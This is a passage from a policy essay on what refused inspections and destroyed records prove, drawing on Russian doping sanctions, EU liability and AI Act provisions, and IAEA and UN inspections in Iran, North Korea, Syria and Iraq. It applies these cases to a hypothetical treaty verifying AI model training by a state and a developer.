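The restrictions lasted two years, though WADA had asked for four. Russia could not host or bid for the Olympics or world championships, and its athletes could not compete under its flag or hear its anthem at those events. Senior officials could not attend, with some exceptions. RUSADA had to pay a fine of up to $100,000 and $1.27 million towards WADA's investigation. RUSADA (2021) rejected the findings about the data but decided not to challenge the award.

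These penalties were in some ways lighter than those for the doping scheme itself. In 2017 the International Olympic Committee had fined Russia's Olympic committee $15 million and admitted to the 2018 Winter Games only those Russians who could show that the scheme had not tainted them. WADA wanted a similar test in 2020. The arbitrators rejected it because athletes might have had to search at least 23 terabytes of data to prove that the alterations did not involve them. Athletes could compete as neutrals without proving anything, unless they were separately banned.

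This seems right. A swimmer who had never failed a test had no control over a server in Moscow, and the arbitrators had no reason to think the deletions made her more likely to be guilty than any other Russian athlete. But the arbitrators acknowledged that, because of the deletions, nobody would ever know how many cheats had escaped punishment. The cover-up protected those athletes and harmed clean teammates, who had to compete without their flag.

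The cover-up failed to protect many other athletes. WADA recovered much of the missing data, according to SwimSwam's *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned*. CNA's *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* reports that by the end of April 2026 the investigation had led to 302 sanctions against 291 Russian athletes in 22 sports. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman LIMS Cases a Milestone for Integrity in Sport* counts 14 world or Olympic medallists among those sanctioned in athletics. These cases rested on data and samples from the laboratory. If the arbitrators had presumed every Russian athlete guilty, they would have punished innocent athletes along with the 291, and investigators would have had less reason to establish who was guilty.

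### A presumption against manufacturers

The European Union chose the third design for its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products. The directive covers software and AI, as Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) notes, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Suppose a woman sues Zenda because its AI assistant wiped her family photographs. According to the European Parliament's summary, she would normally have to prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She probably cannot prove the defect without Zenda's test records. Article 9 lets the court order Zenda to disclose the relevant evidence it has if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. If Zenda fails to disclose it, Article 10 requires the court to presume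 that the assistant was defective.

Zenda could rebut the presumption, and the court could protect Zenda's trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents or accepting redacted ones, as Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains. This protection makes the presumption fairer, because a company that can disclose its records safely has less excuse for withholding them.

Even with the presumption, the woman must still prove that she lost the photographs and that the defect caused the loss, although other presumptions in the directive may help her prove the cause. The court does not have to find that Zenda meant to destroy anything. The remedy is compensation, so a mistake would cost Zenda money but would not lead to a criminal conviction.

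A judge applying this rule does not calculate how much a refusal proves, so it doesn't matter whether innocent manufacturers refuse 5% or 60% of the time. The claimant doesn't have to argue about figures that nobody has. But if the manufacturer offers no rebuttal, the court must sometimes find a defect that it does not believe is likely.

The directive handles destroyed records poorly because its disclosure duty covers evidence at the defendant's "disposal", as quoted in The National Law Review. If Zenda had deleted its test records a year before the woman sued, it could argue it had nothing to disclose. A national court might find another way to count the missing records against Zenda, but the presumption would not clearly apply. The arbitration rules on document production have a similar gap.

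### Where the EU AI Act fits

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission two ways to investigate general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the technical documents that the Act requires it to keep, and for any further information needed to check compliance. The Commission must explain why it wants the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

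If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Act leaves the details of these evaluations and of the procedure for fines to implementing rules.

Under Article 101, a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if it ignores a request for information, supplies misleading answers or denies access for an evaluation.

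The Act therefore combines the first two designs. Refusal is a separate violation, and the Commission does not have to show that the model is dangerous or that the developer broke any other rule. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the other rules, much as an athlete risks the same ban for refusing a test as for failing one. Actual fines can still differ, because the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of each violation. It might well treat a late document as minor.

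None of the three articles requires the Commission to presume another breach from a refusal. If Zenda sold its model in the EU and refused an evaluation, the Commission could fine it for the refusal, but would need other evidence to find that Zenda had failed to control a systemic risk. The Commission can demand safeguards under Article 93 when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, so a developer that blocks the evaluation would also block the most direct route to that demand. However, the same article separately allows the Commission to restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

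The Commission's powers under these articles took effect in August 2026, so there is little practice from which to judge how severely it will punish a refusal or whether it will treat one as evidence of another breach.

### Choosing between the designs

Refusing access is easiest to prove as a separate violation, since the tribunal would need only the treaty, the request and the reply. But a guilty state might choose to pay the penalty for refusing. If the penalty is €10 million for refusing an inspection and €1 billion for training a prohibited model, a state that has trained one will prefer to pay the €10 million.

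Penalizing a refusal of access as heavily as the breach it might hide is meant to remove the incentive to refuse, though it may not fully do so. If a state breaks an AI red line, other governments may not only fine it but also cut off its supply of chips or start building similar models themselves. If they react less strongly to a refusal, a state that has broken a red line would still do better to refuse access, even if the fines are identical. Matching the fines is therefore only a start, and how large the penalty for refusal must be depends on how the parties plan around it.

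Even with equal penalties, the other governments would still not know whether the model exists. That matters less in sport, where a ban keeps athletes out of competition whether or not they doped. A fine would not stop Ruritania from using a model that can attack an electricity grid. If the treaty's main purpose is to prevent such attacks, the penalty for refusal should probably include suspending the model or the computing cluster until inspectors can test it. The tribunal could order this without deciding what the model can do.

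A presumption produces an answer, but it may be wrong. Under the Product Liability Directive, a wrong answer makes a company pay compensation, whereas a wrong finding that Ruritania built a weapon could give its neighbours a pretext for retaliation. The presumption would be safer if the treaty first required a narrow request, an offer of managed access and a warning, and if the presumption ended as soon as Ruritania allowed the test. Ruritania could then always rebut it with the weights, provided nobody had altered them.

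An adverse presumption is a much better response to withheld weights than to overwritten checkpoints, because a party can rebut it by producing the weights but can't produce checkpoints that no longer exist. A strict duty to keep checkpoints would let the tribunal punish their loss without guessing what they contained.

A treaty could make refusal a separate violation and also let the tribunal treat it as evidence of another, as the European Court of Human Rights may do when a government withholds documents. The tribunal would need separate reasons for each finding, because a refusal can breach the duty to cooperate without being evidence about Zenda's model. If the tribunal had already punished the refusal with the full penalty for a prohibited training run, it should not impose that penalty again after inferring from the same refusal that the run took place.

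## What has the IAEA concluded from refused access and cleared sites in Iran?

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check that they are not using nuclear material to make them. Each signs a safeguards agreement based on a 1972 model known as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 19 of the model, the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, may report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons.

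Diversion means using nuclear material for a weapon when the state has promised to use it peacefully. Under paragraph 19, the Board can act on a gap in the IAEA's knowledge that the state has failed to fill, without evidence that diversion happened. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) traces the wording to negotiators who thought inspectors would rarely be able to prove diversion and wanted the Board to be able to act on unresolved suspicion. To protect states, they also required the Board to consider how much assurance earlier inspections have provided and to allow the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

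A finding under paragraph 19 therefore reveals little about how likely diversion is. The IAEA could be unable to verify a state's activities whether the chance that it had diverted uranium was 5% or 95%. In Keynes's terms, the finding means that the evidence has little weight, whichever side it favours. An AI inspectorate could truthfully report that it was unable to verify activities at Zenda as soon as Ruritania refused it access.

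A state can also fail to comply simply by refusing to cooperate, and then the Board does not have to decide whether the state diverted anything. Carlson thinks it reasonable to assume that a state refusing inspections may be hiding diversion, but says the refusal will probably prevent the IAEA from finding out. He also rejects the argument that a state must have diverted material if the Board doesn't know what the material was for. The evidence must make diversion more likely than not.

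Even undeclared nuclear material does not always lead to a finding of non-compliance. Carlson would start by expecting the state to show that its failure was unrelated to diversion. South Korea in 2004 and Egypt a few years later had both failed to declare material or activities, and the Board considered the breaches very serious. But both countries showed signs of poor training and weak regulation, and the Board found neither in non-compliance.

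### Iran's undeclared work and the 2005 finding

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970. In 2003, after inspectors had begun asking about undeclared sites, the IAEA reported that Iran had for years processed uranium and built facilities without declaring either. By then, Iran had admitted much of this.

On 24 September 2005 the IAEA's Board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" of its safeguards agreement, described in an earlier report, constituted non-compliance. It separately cited Iran's history of concealment and the resulting "absence of confidence" that its nuclear programme was entirely peaceful. The vote was 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions. The Board did not say when it would report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*.

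It did so in 2006. The Security Council told Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and cooperate with the IAEA, and imposed sanctions when Iran did not. Iran accepted limits on its programme in a 2015 deal with six world powers, and the Security Council suspended the sanctions. In December 2015 the IAEA issued its "final assessment" of Iran's past work with possible military uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), and the Board closed the file.

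The IAEA based its 2005 finding on undeclared work it had discovered, so it did not need an adverse inference. It had not found a weapon or proved that Iran had diverted material to make one.

### Four undeclared sites

In 2019 the IAEA began asking Iran about four places where it suspected undeclared nuclear work. One was Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, where Iran had demolished the buildings and levelled the ground in 2003 and 2004. The IAEA (2025) decided that a visit would have no value for verification because so little was left.

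Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in 2019 and, after Iran had refused them access for months, at Varamin and Marivan in 2020. At all three sites they found uranium particles produced by human activity. Iran suggested that saboteurs might have contaminated Turquzabad, and said that Varamin had been a plant for making sodium sulphate, an industrial chemical. It attributed the particles at Marivan to laboratory equipment at an old mine. In 2023 the IAEA accepted the Marivan explanation as possible and stopped asking about the particles there, but it did not find Iran's answers about Turquzabad and Varamin technically credible.

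The Board asked for a full assessment, which Director General Rafael Grossi completed on 31 May 2025 in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). He concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), the IAEA now believed that Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin had belonged to one undeclared programme. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) quotes the IAEA as saying that the programme lasted "until the early 2000s". Iran had stored material or heavily contaminated equipment from it at Turquzabad between 2009 and 2018, then moved it somewhere unknown.

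Grossi was much less definite about what happened to the uranium. The IAEA had good evidence that undeclared material had existed, but could not tell whether Iran had used it up, mixed it with declared material or kept it outside safeguards. It did not draw the worst inference from the cleared sites and Iran's poor answers, which would have been that Iran had kept the uranium outside safeguards.

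This caution seems right. Iran would have had good reason to clear Lavisan-Shian if it had done secret work there, whether or not any uranium from that work survived twenty years later. So the demolition is some evidence of past undeclared work but hardly any of a present stockpile.

### The cameras and continuity of knowledge

The 2015 deal let the IAEA watch parts of the nuclear programme that Iran's safeguards agreement did not routinely cover, including the workshops that made centrifuges for enriching uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to the workshops in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal.

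In the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Grossi reported that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge (an unbroken record of what Iran had made and where it was) about centrifuge production. If inspectors returned to a workshop, they could count the centrifuges there, but not those Iran had made since 2021 and taken elsewhere. They could estimate that number from purchases and production capacity, but the estimate might be too rough, because a secret enrichment plant might need only a few hundred centrifuges.

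Zenda's overwritten checkpoints leave the same kind of gap, which later access to the final weights would not fill.

Removing the cameras damaged the IAEA's knowledge much more than Iran's legal position, because Iran had accepted them under the deal, not under its basic safeguards agreement. Iran's decision, also in February 2021, to stop applying modified Code 3.1 is harder to defend. This rule requires a state to send design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The IAEA says Iran accepted the rule in 2003 and cannot withdraw from it on its own.

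### What the Board found on 12 June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time since 2005. The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations* reports that 19 of the 35 members voted in favour. The resolution has the same title as Grossi's report and contains three findings that are easy to confuse.

The Board based its finding of non-compliance on Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to provide "full and timely cooperation regarding undeclared nuclear material and activities at multiple undeclared locations". In the next paragraph, it found that the IAEA was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", which is the language of paragraph 19. It then found that Grossi's inability to give an assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

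The Board did not find that Iran had diverted uranium or was building a weapon. It noted Grossi's conclusion that Iran had left material and activities undeclared but, unlike in 2005, did not make this the formal basis for non-compliance. In the preamble, it described Iran's clearing of sites and inaccurate explanations as "consistent with concealment efforts". This wording falls short of an adverse inference because it doesn't specify what the missing evidence would have shown.

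The Board also asked Iran to explain the particles at the two remaining sites, say where the material and equipment had gone, and provide whatever documents and access the IAEA needed. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council to give Iran time to comply. Israel attacked Iran the next morning.

The *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, Iran's response to Grossi's report from its Permanent Mission in Vienna, argued that the lack of evidence of diversion "reaffirms the peaceful nature of Iran's nuclear program". But failing to find evidence is reassuring only if inspectors had a good chance of finding it, and nobody could have found much at Lavisan-Shian. The note is still a fair reply to anyone who treated the June resolution as proof of a bomb programme.

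### The uranium that nobody has checked since June 2025

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says the agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors for safety by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

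The IAEA estimates that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. Weapons typically use about 90%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this stock. If Iran enriched it further, it would be enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's yardstick, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The IAEA thinks more than 200 kg survived at one site but has been unable to check, though inspectors should normally verify such material every month.

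The IAEA and Iran came close to a solution in Cairo in September 2025, when Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution asking for information about the uranium. According to Davenport (2025) in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the resolution prompted Iran to cancel.

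In February 2026 the IAEA saw in satellite images that there was regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels and to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared shortly before the attacks and inspectors had never seen. Iran replied that both had been attacked. The IAEA then offered to begin by examining the new plant's design at the offices of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, but Iran had not arranged this when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

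On 10 June 2026 the Board passed another resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. The Board repeated its 2025 finding of non-compliance and regretted Iran's "continued failure to remedy" it, including Iran's refusal to let inspectors verify the declared uranium. This conflates two separate complaints. The 2025 finding concerned old, undeclared sites, and Iran could not remedy that non-compliance just by opening the bombed plants. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger voting against.

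| Date | Vote | What the Board decided about Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | 22 for, 1 against, 12 abstentions | Non-compliance, for undeclared nuclear work |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 for | Non-compliance, for failing to cooperate over undeclared sites; IAEA unable to verify that there was no diversion |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 for, 3 against, 10 abstentions | The 2025 finding still stands; regret that Iran has also withheld access to declared uranium |
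| 9 September 2026 | 23 for, 3 against, 8 abstentions | Iran reported to the Security Council |

Even specialists sometimes treat these decisions as one. The Board made its finding of non-compliance the day before the American and Israeli attacks started, so neither the attacks nor Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites can explain it. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) nevertheless dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to that refusal. An Iranian spokesman, defending Iran, told state television that the alleged non-compliance stems from the attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)).

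The September vote was also late because the Board had repeatedly put off reporting Iran's non-compliance in the hope that Iran would cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by four Western governments. The statement adds that the Board had to report non-compliance once it found it.

In a report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the IAEA still could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. The agency had lost continuity of knowledge about the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Iran had let inspectors visit the Bushehr power plant twice in the previous three months but had told them nothing about the status of its other facilities. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, correctly said that the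 report did not prove that Iran had diverted anything.

### Iran's case for keeping inspectors out

Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, told the Board in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that his country had not suspended its obligations but could not perform them. He relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in some cases allows a state to suspend a treaty obligation when events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. He also pointed out that the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors because Iran was unsafe. In a diplomatic paper, Iran (2026) counted at least 17 waves of attacks on its nuclear facilities between June 2025 and April 2026.

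Iran also fears that inspectors would help its enemies choose targets. Iran Daily printed the argument that the IAEA would pass what it learned to its Board, and that the information could then reach the attackers. Iran would find it hard to trust two of the governments receiving it, since the United States has bombed Iran and Britain has backed the resolutions against it. In November 2026 the US offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Grossi promised to protect confidential information, but the fear is reasonable even if no inspector has ever leaked anything. The IAEA does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, and the location would be useful to anyone planning to bomb it.

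Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, made Iran's strongest objection when he said, in a post quoted by Dawn, that nobody can bomb facilities under safeguards and then use the consequences "as 'ambiguity' against Iran". Paragraph 19 is vulnerable to this objection because its test is whether the IAEA can verify, regardless of who prevented it. If Ruritania's enemies bombed Zenda's data centre and destroyed its checkpoints, inspectors could no more verify the training run than if Zenda had wiped the disks itself. They should report the gap in either case, but a tribunal should draw an adverse inference only if Ruritania or Zenda was responsible.

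For these reasons, Iran's refusals since June 2025 are much weaker evidence of diversion than they would be in peacetime. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a country bombed in this way would refuse access 95% of the time if it had diverted uranium and 85% of the time if it had not. A refusal would then raise a 20% probability of diversion only to 22%.

However, danger does not explain every refusal. Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr site at the start of June 2026, even though attacks in March and April had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. The risk of revealing targets explains this better, because Bushehr's location is well known. But Iran still refused access in the summer of 2026 to the Tehran Research Reactor, whose location is also well known and which the IAEA says the 2025 attacks did not affect.

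Iran has also bargained over inspections. President Masoud Pezeshkian told Fox News in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In November Gharibabadi said that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Offering access in return for concessions weakens Iran's legal excuse that access is impossible, but it doesn't make diversion much more likely, since a country that still had all its uranium could bargain in the same way.

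The safeguards agreement already covers temporary dangers. Carlson cites a provision that lets a state limit access for a time in cases such as a major safety problem, but requires it to promptly arrange another way for the IAEA to do its work. The Cairo agreement could have provided that alternative, and ending it is one of Iran's less defensible decisions. Iran could also send a written account of its uranium without letting anyone into a damaged tunnel, though a full account would reveal where the uranium is.

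Najafi blamed the war for the loss of continuity of knowledge. The war does largely explain how the gap in the uranium records began, and the IAEA has acknowledged that the attacks "created an unprecedented situation". But the gap in the centrifuge records began in 2021, when Iran ended the IAEA's access. Najafi also complained that the Board had ignored its own 2015 decision to close Iran's file. According to Tabnak, Grossi replied in an October 2026 letter that the recent resolutions concern issues the IAEA has identified since 2020.

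Najafi argued more broadly that the Board cannot find non-compliance without credible evidence of a breach, and that the IAEA has never reported the diversion of "one gram". The second claim does not rebut the 2025 finding, because the breach was Iran's failure to cooperate, and the Board had six years of unanswered questions as evidence of that.

### North Korea and Syria

The Board had used paragraph 19 against North Korea in 1993. North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, but the IAEA's samples indicated several operations. The agency asked for a special inspection of two sites that it thought held nuclear waste, which could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea refused and then announced that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April 1993 the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the IAEA could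 not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

North Korea's refusal was much better evidence than Iran's recent ones, because the IAEA had already found a discrepancy and asked for access to two sites that could explain it, and because North Korea was not under attack. Its 2006 nuclear test does not prove how much plutonium it had hidden by 1993, since it separated more in between.

The Board went further in the case of Syria. Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007, and Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the same spot. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. Syria refused further access and said the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the IAEA thought unlikely.

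The IAEA still had other evidence, including images of the building before its destruction, signs of a cooling system and records of Syrian purchases. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. The next month the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find that Syria had failed to comply by building an undeclared reactor and not providing its design. The Board therefore found the underlying breach, which it has not done over Iran's 60% enriched uranium. Syria's clearance of the site supported the finding but would have proved little without the images, since a government might also clear the ruins of a secret missile factory.

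In September 2025 the IAEA reported that samples taken in 2024 at one of three places thought to be connected with Dair Alzour contained many particles of processed natural uranium. This strengthens the case that Syria had a secret nuclear programme, though it does not show what stood at Dair Alzour. The government that took over after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 let inspectors take more samples in June 2025, but told them it had no information that could explain the particles.

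## Why would a party with nothing to hide obstruct inspectors?

Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors for much of the 1990s and then kept them out from December 1998 to November 2002. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned its captured leaders. It reported in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) that it had found no evidence that Saddam Hussein still had stocks of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anyone who inferred from Iraq's obstruction that it was hiding such stocks was probably wrong.

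Iraq had other things to hide, including past programmes, illegal arms purchases and its president's movements. This makes it a good case for studying how much obstruction can prove about a particular accusation.

### The weapons Iraq destroyed in secret

After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to let international inspectors supervise the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 km. The IAEA was to dismantle Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The resolution made Iraq's right to resume oil exports depend on disarmament.

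Iraq declared only some of its missiles and chemical weapons, and tried to hide its nuclear and biological programmes altogether. Saddam expected sanctions to last no more than three years, so limited concessions seemed enough. But the inspections were more thorough than he had expected. In July 1991 he ordered his son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who ran the arms industry, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons without telling the inspectors, and Iraq did not document the destruction.

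The inspectors later tried to match the weapons Iraq had made against those it had used or destroyed, but Iraq could not prove what had happened to many of the weapons. In 1997 inspectors also took samples from the remains of missile warheads that Iraq said had never held chemical agents. Laboratories found traces of the nerve agent VX, as did a second round of American tests, but French and Swiss tests were inconclusive. Iraq accused the Americans of tampering with the samples.

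Amir al-Sa'adi, an adviser to Saddam, later said that the secret destruction had harmed Iraq as much as the decision to invade Kuwait. When the FBI questioned him in 2004, Saddam also acknowledged that the secret destruction was a mistake, according to *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009).

A full record of the destruction would have hurt Iraq in 1991 by revealing weapons it had not declared, but by 2002 it would have helped Iraq by showing that the weapons were gone. Anyone who inferred that the missing records were unfavourable would therefore have been right that Iraq's 1991 declarations were false, but wrong to conclude that it still had the weapons in 2002.

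A tribunal could make the same mistake about Zenda. Suppose Zenda trained the prohibited model, panicked, and secretly deleted the weights and the training log. The tribunal could correctly infer that Zenda had trained the model but wrongly conclude that it still had a copy. Zenda would also find it harder than Iraq did to prove the destruction, because a destroyed warhead leaves fragments that inspectors can count, while a copy of a deleted file could be on any disk.

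### How Iraq blocked and delayed inspections

In 1991, inspectors often gave a day's notice of where they were going, which let Iraqi officials remove forbidden material and bring it back afterwards. Guards also hid truckloads of technical documents from the weapons programmes.

In August 1995 Husayn Kamil fled to Jordan, and the Iraqi regime feared he would tell the UN about the documents. Guards burned about a quarter of them, then took the rest to his chicken farm to make it look as if he had hidden them. Inspectors noticed pebbles among the dust on the boxes, as though somebody had just thrown dirt over them. Iraq also had to admit that its biological weapons programme was larger than it had said the month before.

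Iraq's leaders considered the handover a gesture of goodwill. The inspectors took it as confirmation that Iraq had been deceiving them and began searching for documents at places linked to senior regime members. In 1997 Iraq burned documents, barred inspectors from sites and banned American inspectors.

In July 1998 an inspector found a paper at air force headquarters that listed the chemical munitions Iraq had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s. The paper would have helped the inspectors check how many munitions should be left, but Iraqi officials took it out of the inspector's hands. Husam Amin, who ran the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors, later said the regime feared Iran would use such papers to claim compensation for its dead and injured. Iraq stopped cooperating in August. It briefly relented in November under threat of American air strikes, but the inspectors left in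 December, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country.

For the first few years, Iraq obstructed inspectors to hide something forbidden. It invented a cover story for Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, and the plant survived until inspectors supervised its destruction in 1996. The Survey Group thought Iraq had essentially no militarily significant stocks by the mid-1990s, but Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after that. Since Iraq obstructed inspectors both with and without such stocks, its obstruction was weak evidence that it still had them.

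### What Resolution 1441 required

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, in particular for failing to cooperate with inspectors and to complete its disarmament. It gave inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any site or record, and the right to interview anyone in private. Iraq also had to submit a new declaration of its weapons programmes. False statements or omissions in that declaration, together with a failure to cooperate fully, would count as a further material breach, which the Council would assess.

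Resolution 1441 treated non-cooperation as a breach but did not direct the Council to presume from it that Iraq had weapons. Iraq could therefore have violated the resolution even if it had destroyed its last chemical shell years earlier.

Saddam resisted at first, but in December he told senior officials to cooperate completely. Inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that were new to them, before they left in March 2003. Iraq dropped its opposition to surveillance flights and private interviews only gradually. According to a former Iraqi official, the regime saw any meeting between its scientists and foreigners as a threat to its security, even if the scientists had no weapons to reveal.

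A tribunal judging Iraq in March 2003 would have had to consider these inspections along with the obstruction of the 1990s. The inspections were more recent, so they were better evidence of what Iraq had at the time.

### What the Survey Group found

The Survey Group left open the possibility that Iraq still had some weapons in 2003, though not enough to be militarily significant. The Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation into the war, quotes the Group's head, Charles Duelfer, as calling that possibility small.

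Saddam was not wholly innocent. The Survey Group concluded that he wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended and kept scientists together for that purpose. It found no written plan and relied largely on what his lieutenants had heard him say or had inferred. Iraq was also building a missile that had flown 183 km in tests, beyond the 150 km limit, and officials hid papers about illegal purchases of conventional arms.

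The evidence about Iraq's motives is weaker than the evidence about its weapons stocks. Much of the evidence about motives comes from prisoners who feared prosecution, and the Iraq Survey Group noticed that many of them blamed people who could not contradict them because they were dead or had fled. One of these was Husayn Kamil, whom the regime had killed in 1996.

### Did Iraq want to deter Iran?

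One explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran, which he had fought for eight years, to suspect that he still had weapons. The Survey Group reported that he thought Iran was more cautious because the UN had not established whether he had any. He told his generals that he had "something in his hand", and many believed that Iraq had a hidden weapon until he told them in December 2002 that it did not.

Saddam's interviews with the FBI partly support this explanation. The Spokesman-Review quotes an agent's notes from June 2004, in which Saddam called the threat from Iran "the major factor" in his refusal to let inspectors return. Fox News reports that he also said inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to inflict the most damage. According to the notes quoted by 6abc, he thought Iraq could survive another American strike and that exposing its weaknesses to Iran was more dangerous.

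These remarks show that Saddam wanted to hide Iraq's weaknesses, which is not quite the same as pretending to have chemical weapons. A country with no forbidden weapons and no wish to bluff might still want to hide the location of its air defences from an enemy. Saddam also had a reason to present his refusal as a clever strategy after it had led to his overthrow.

Some of Iraq's conduct is hard to explain as a deliberate bluff. Iraq publicly denied having the weapons, and it secretly destroyed them in 1991 to make inspectors believe it had nothing more to declare. Ali Hasan al-Majid, one of Saddam's closest advisers, said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy, though a bluffing leader might not have told his advisers.

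### The cheater's dilemma

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers another explanation, which is that Iraq could not get sanctions lifted while it denied its past programmes, but each new admission also made relief less likely. The handover at the chicken farm, for example, gave inspectors reason to suspect that there was still more to find. Saddam later asked his ministers whether they preferred "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", since he expected sanctions either way.

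Braut-Hegghammer thinks principal-agent problems made this worse. These arise when the people who carry out orders have different interests or information from those who give them. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a notice for one of her seminars, Iraqi officials still acted as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

The Survey Group's interviews suggest that Iraqi officials may have destroyed documents out of fear. In 1997 the minister in charge of military industry made his staff certify, on pain of death, that they had no documents about forbidden weapons. A year later, a court sent an air force brigadier to prison because inspectors had found the paper on chemical munitions. An official with an old document could be executed for keeping it or jailed if inspectors saw it, so burning it may have seemed safest. But each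 burned document made it harder for Iraq to prove which weapons it had destroyed.

Nobody in the regime could be sure what the others were hiding. The same ministry hid purchases from the Iraqi office responsible for enforcing the UN's rules. In 2001 Saddam asked the minister, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, whether he was running any programmes Saddam did not know about. The following year Huwaysh wondered whether Saddam had hidden weapons from him.

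### Protecting Saddam

Some of Iraq's obstruction had more to do with keeping Saddam Hussein alive than with hiding weapons. He rarely slept in the same place two days running, and he believed inspectors could reveal his location to American bombers. In late 1998 he ordered officials to keep inspectors out of a Ba'ath Party headquarters. A former official said he did this to hide his whereabouts, not weapons. Another said Saddam once left a presidential site through the back gate when inspectors arrived.

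Concern for Saddam Hussein's safety can explain why Iraq resisted inspections of palaces, but not why it hid documents about weapons or destroyed missiles in secret. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, agreed special rules with Iraq for inspecting presidential sites. If Saddam's safety had been the only problem, those rules should have mostly solved it. But Iraq suspended cooperation with the inspectors that August and halted all their work, including monitoring, on 31 October.

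The cheater's dilemma best explains Iraq's conduct as a whole, because it accounts for the secret destruction, the partial admissions and the disorder among officials. Fear of Iran probably contributed to the refusal to readmit inspectors between 1998 and 2002, though Saddam's belief that cooperation would not end sanctions might have been enough by itself. None of these explanations makes all of Iraq's conduct innocent, because in the early years Iraq was also protecting an active weapons plant and knowledge it hoped to use again.

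### Innocent motives in an AI dispute

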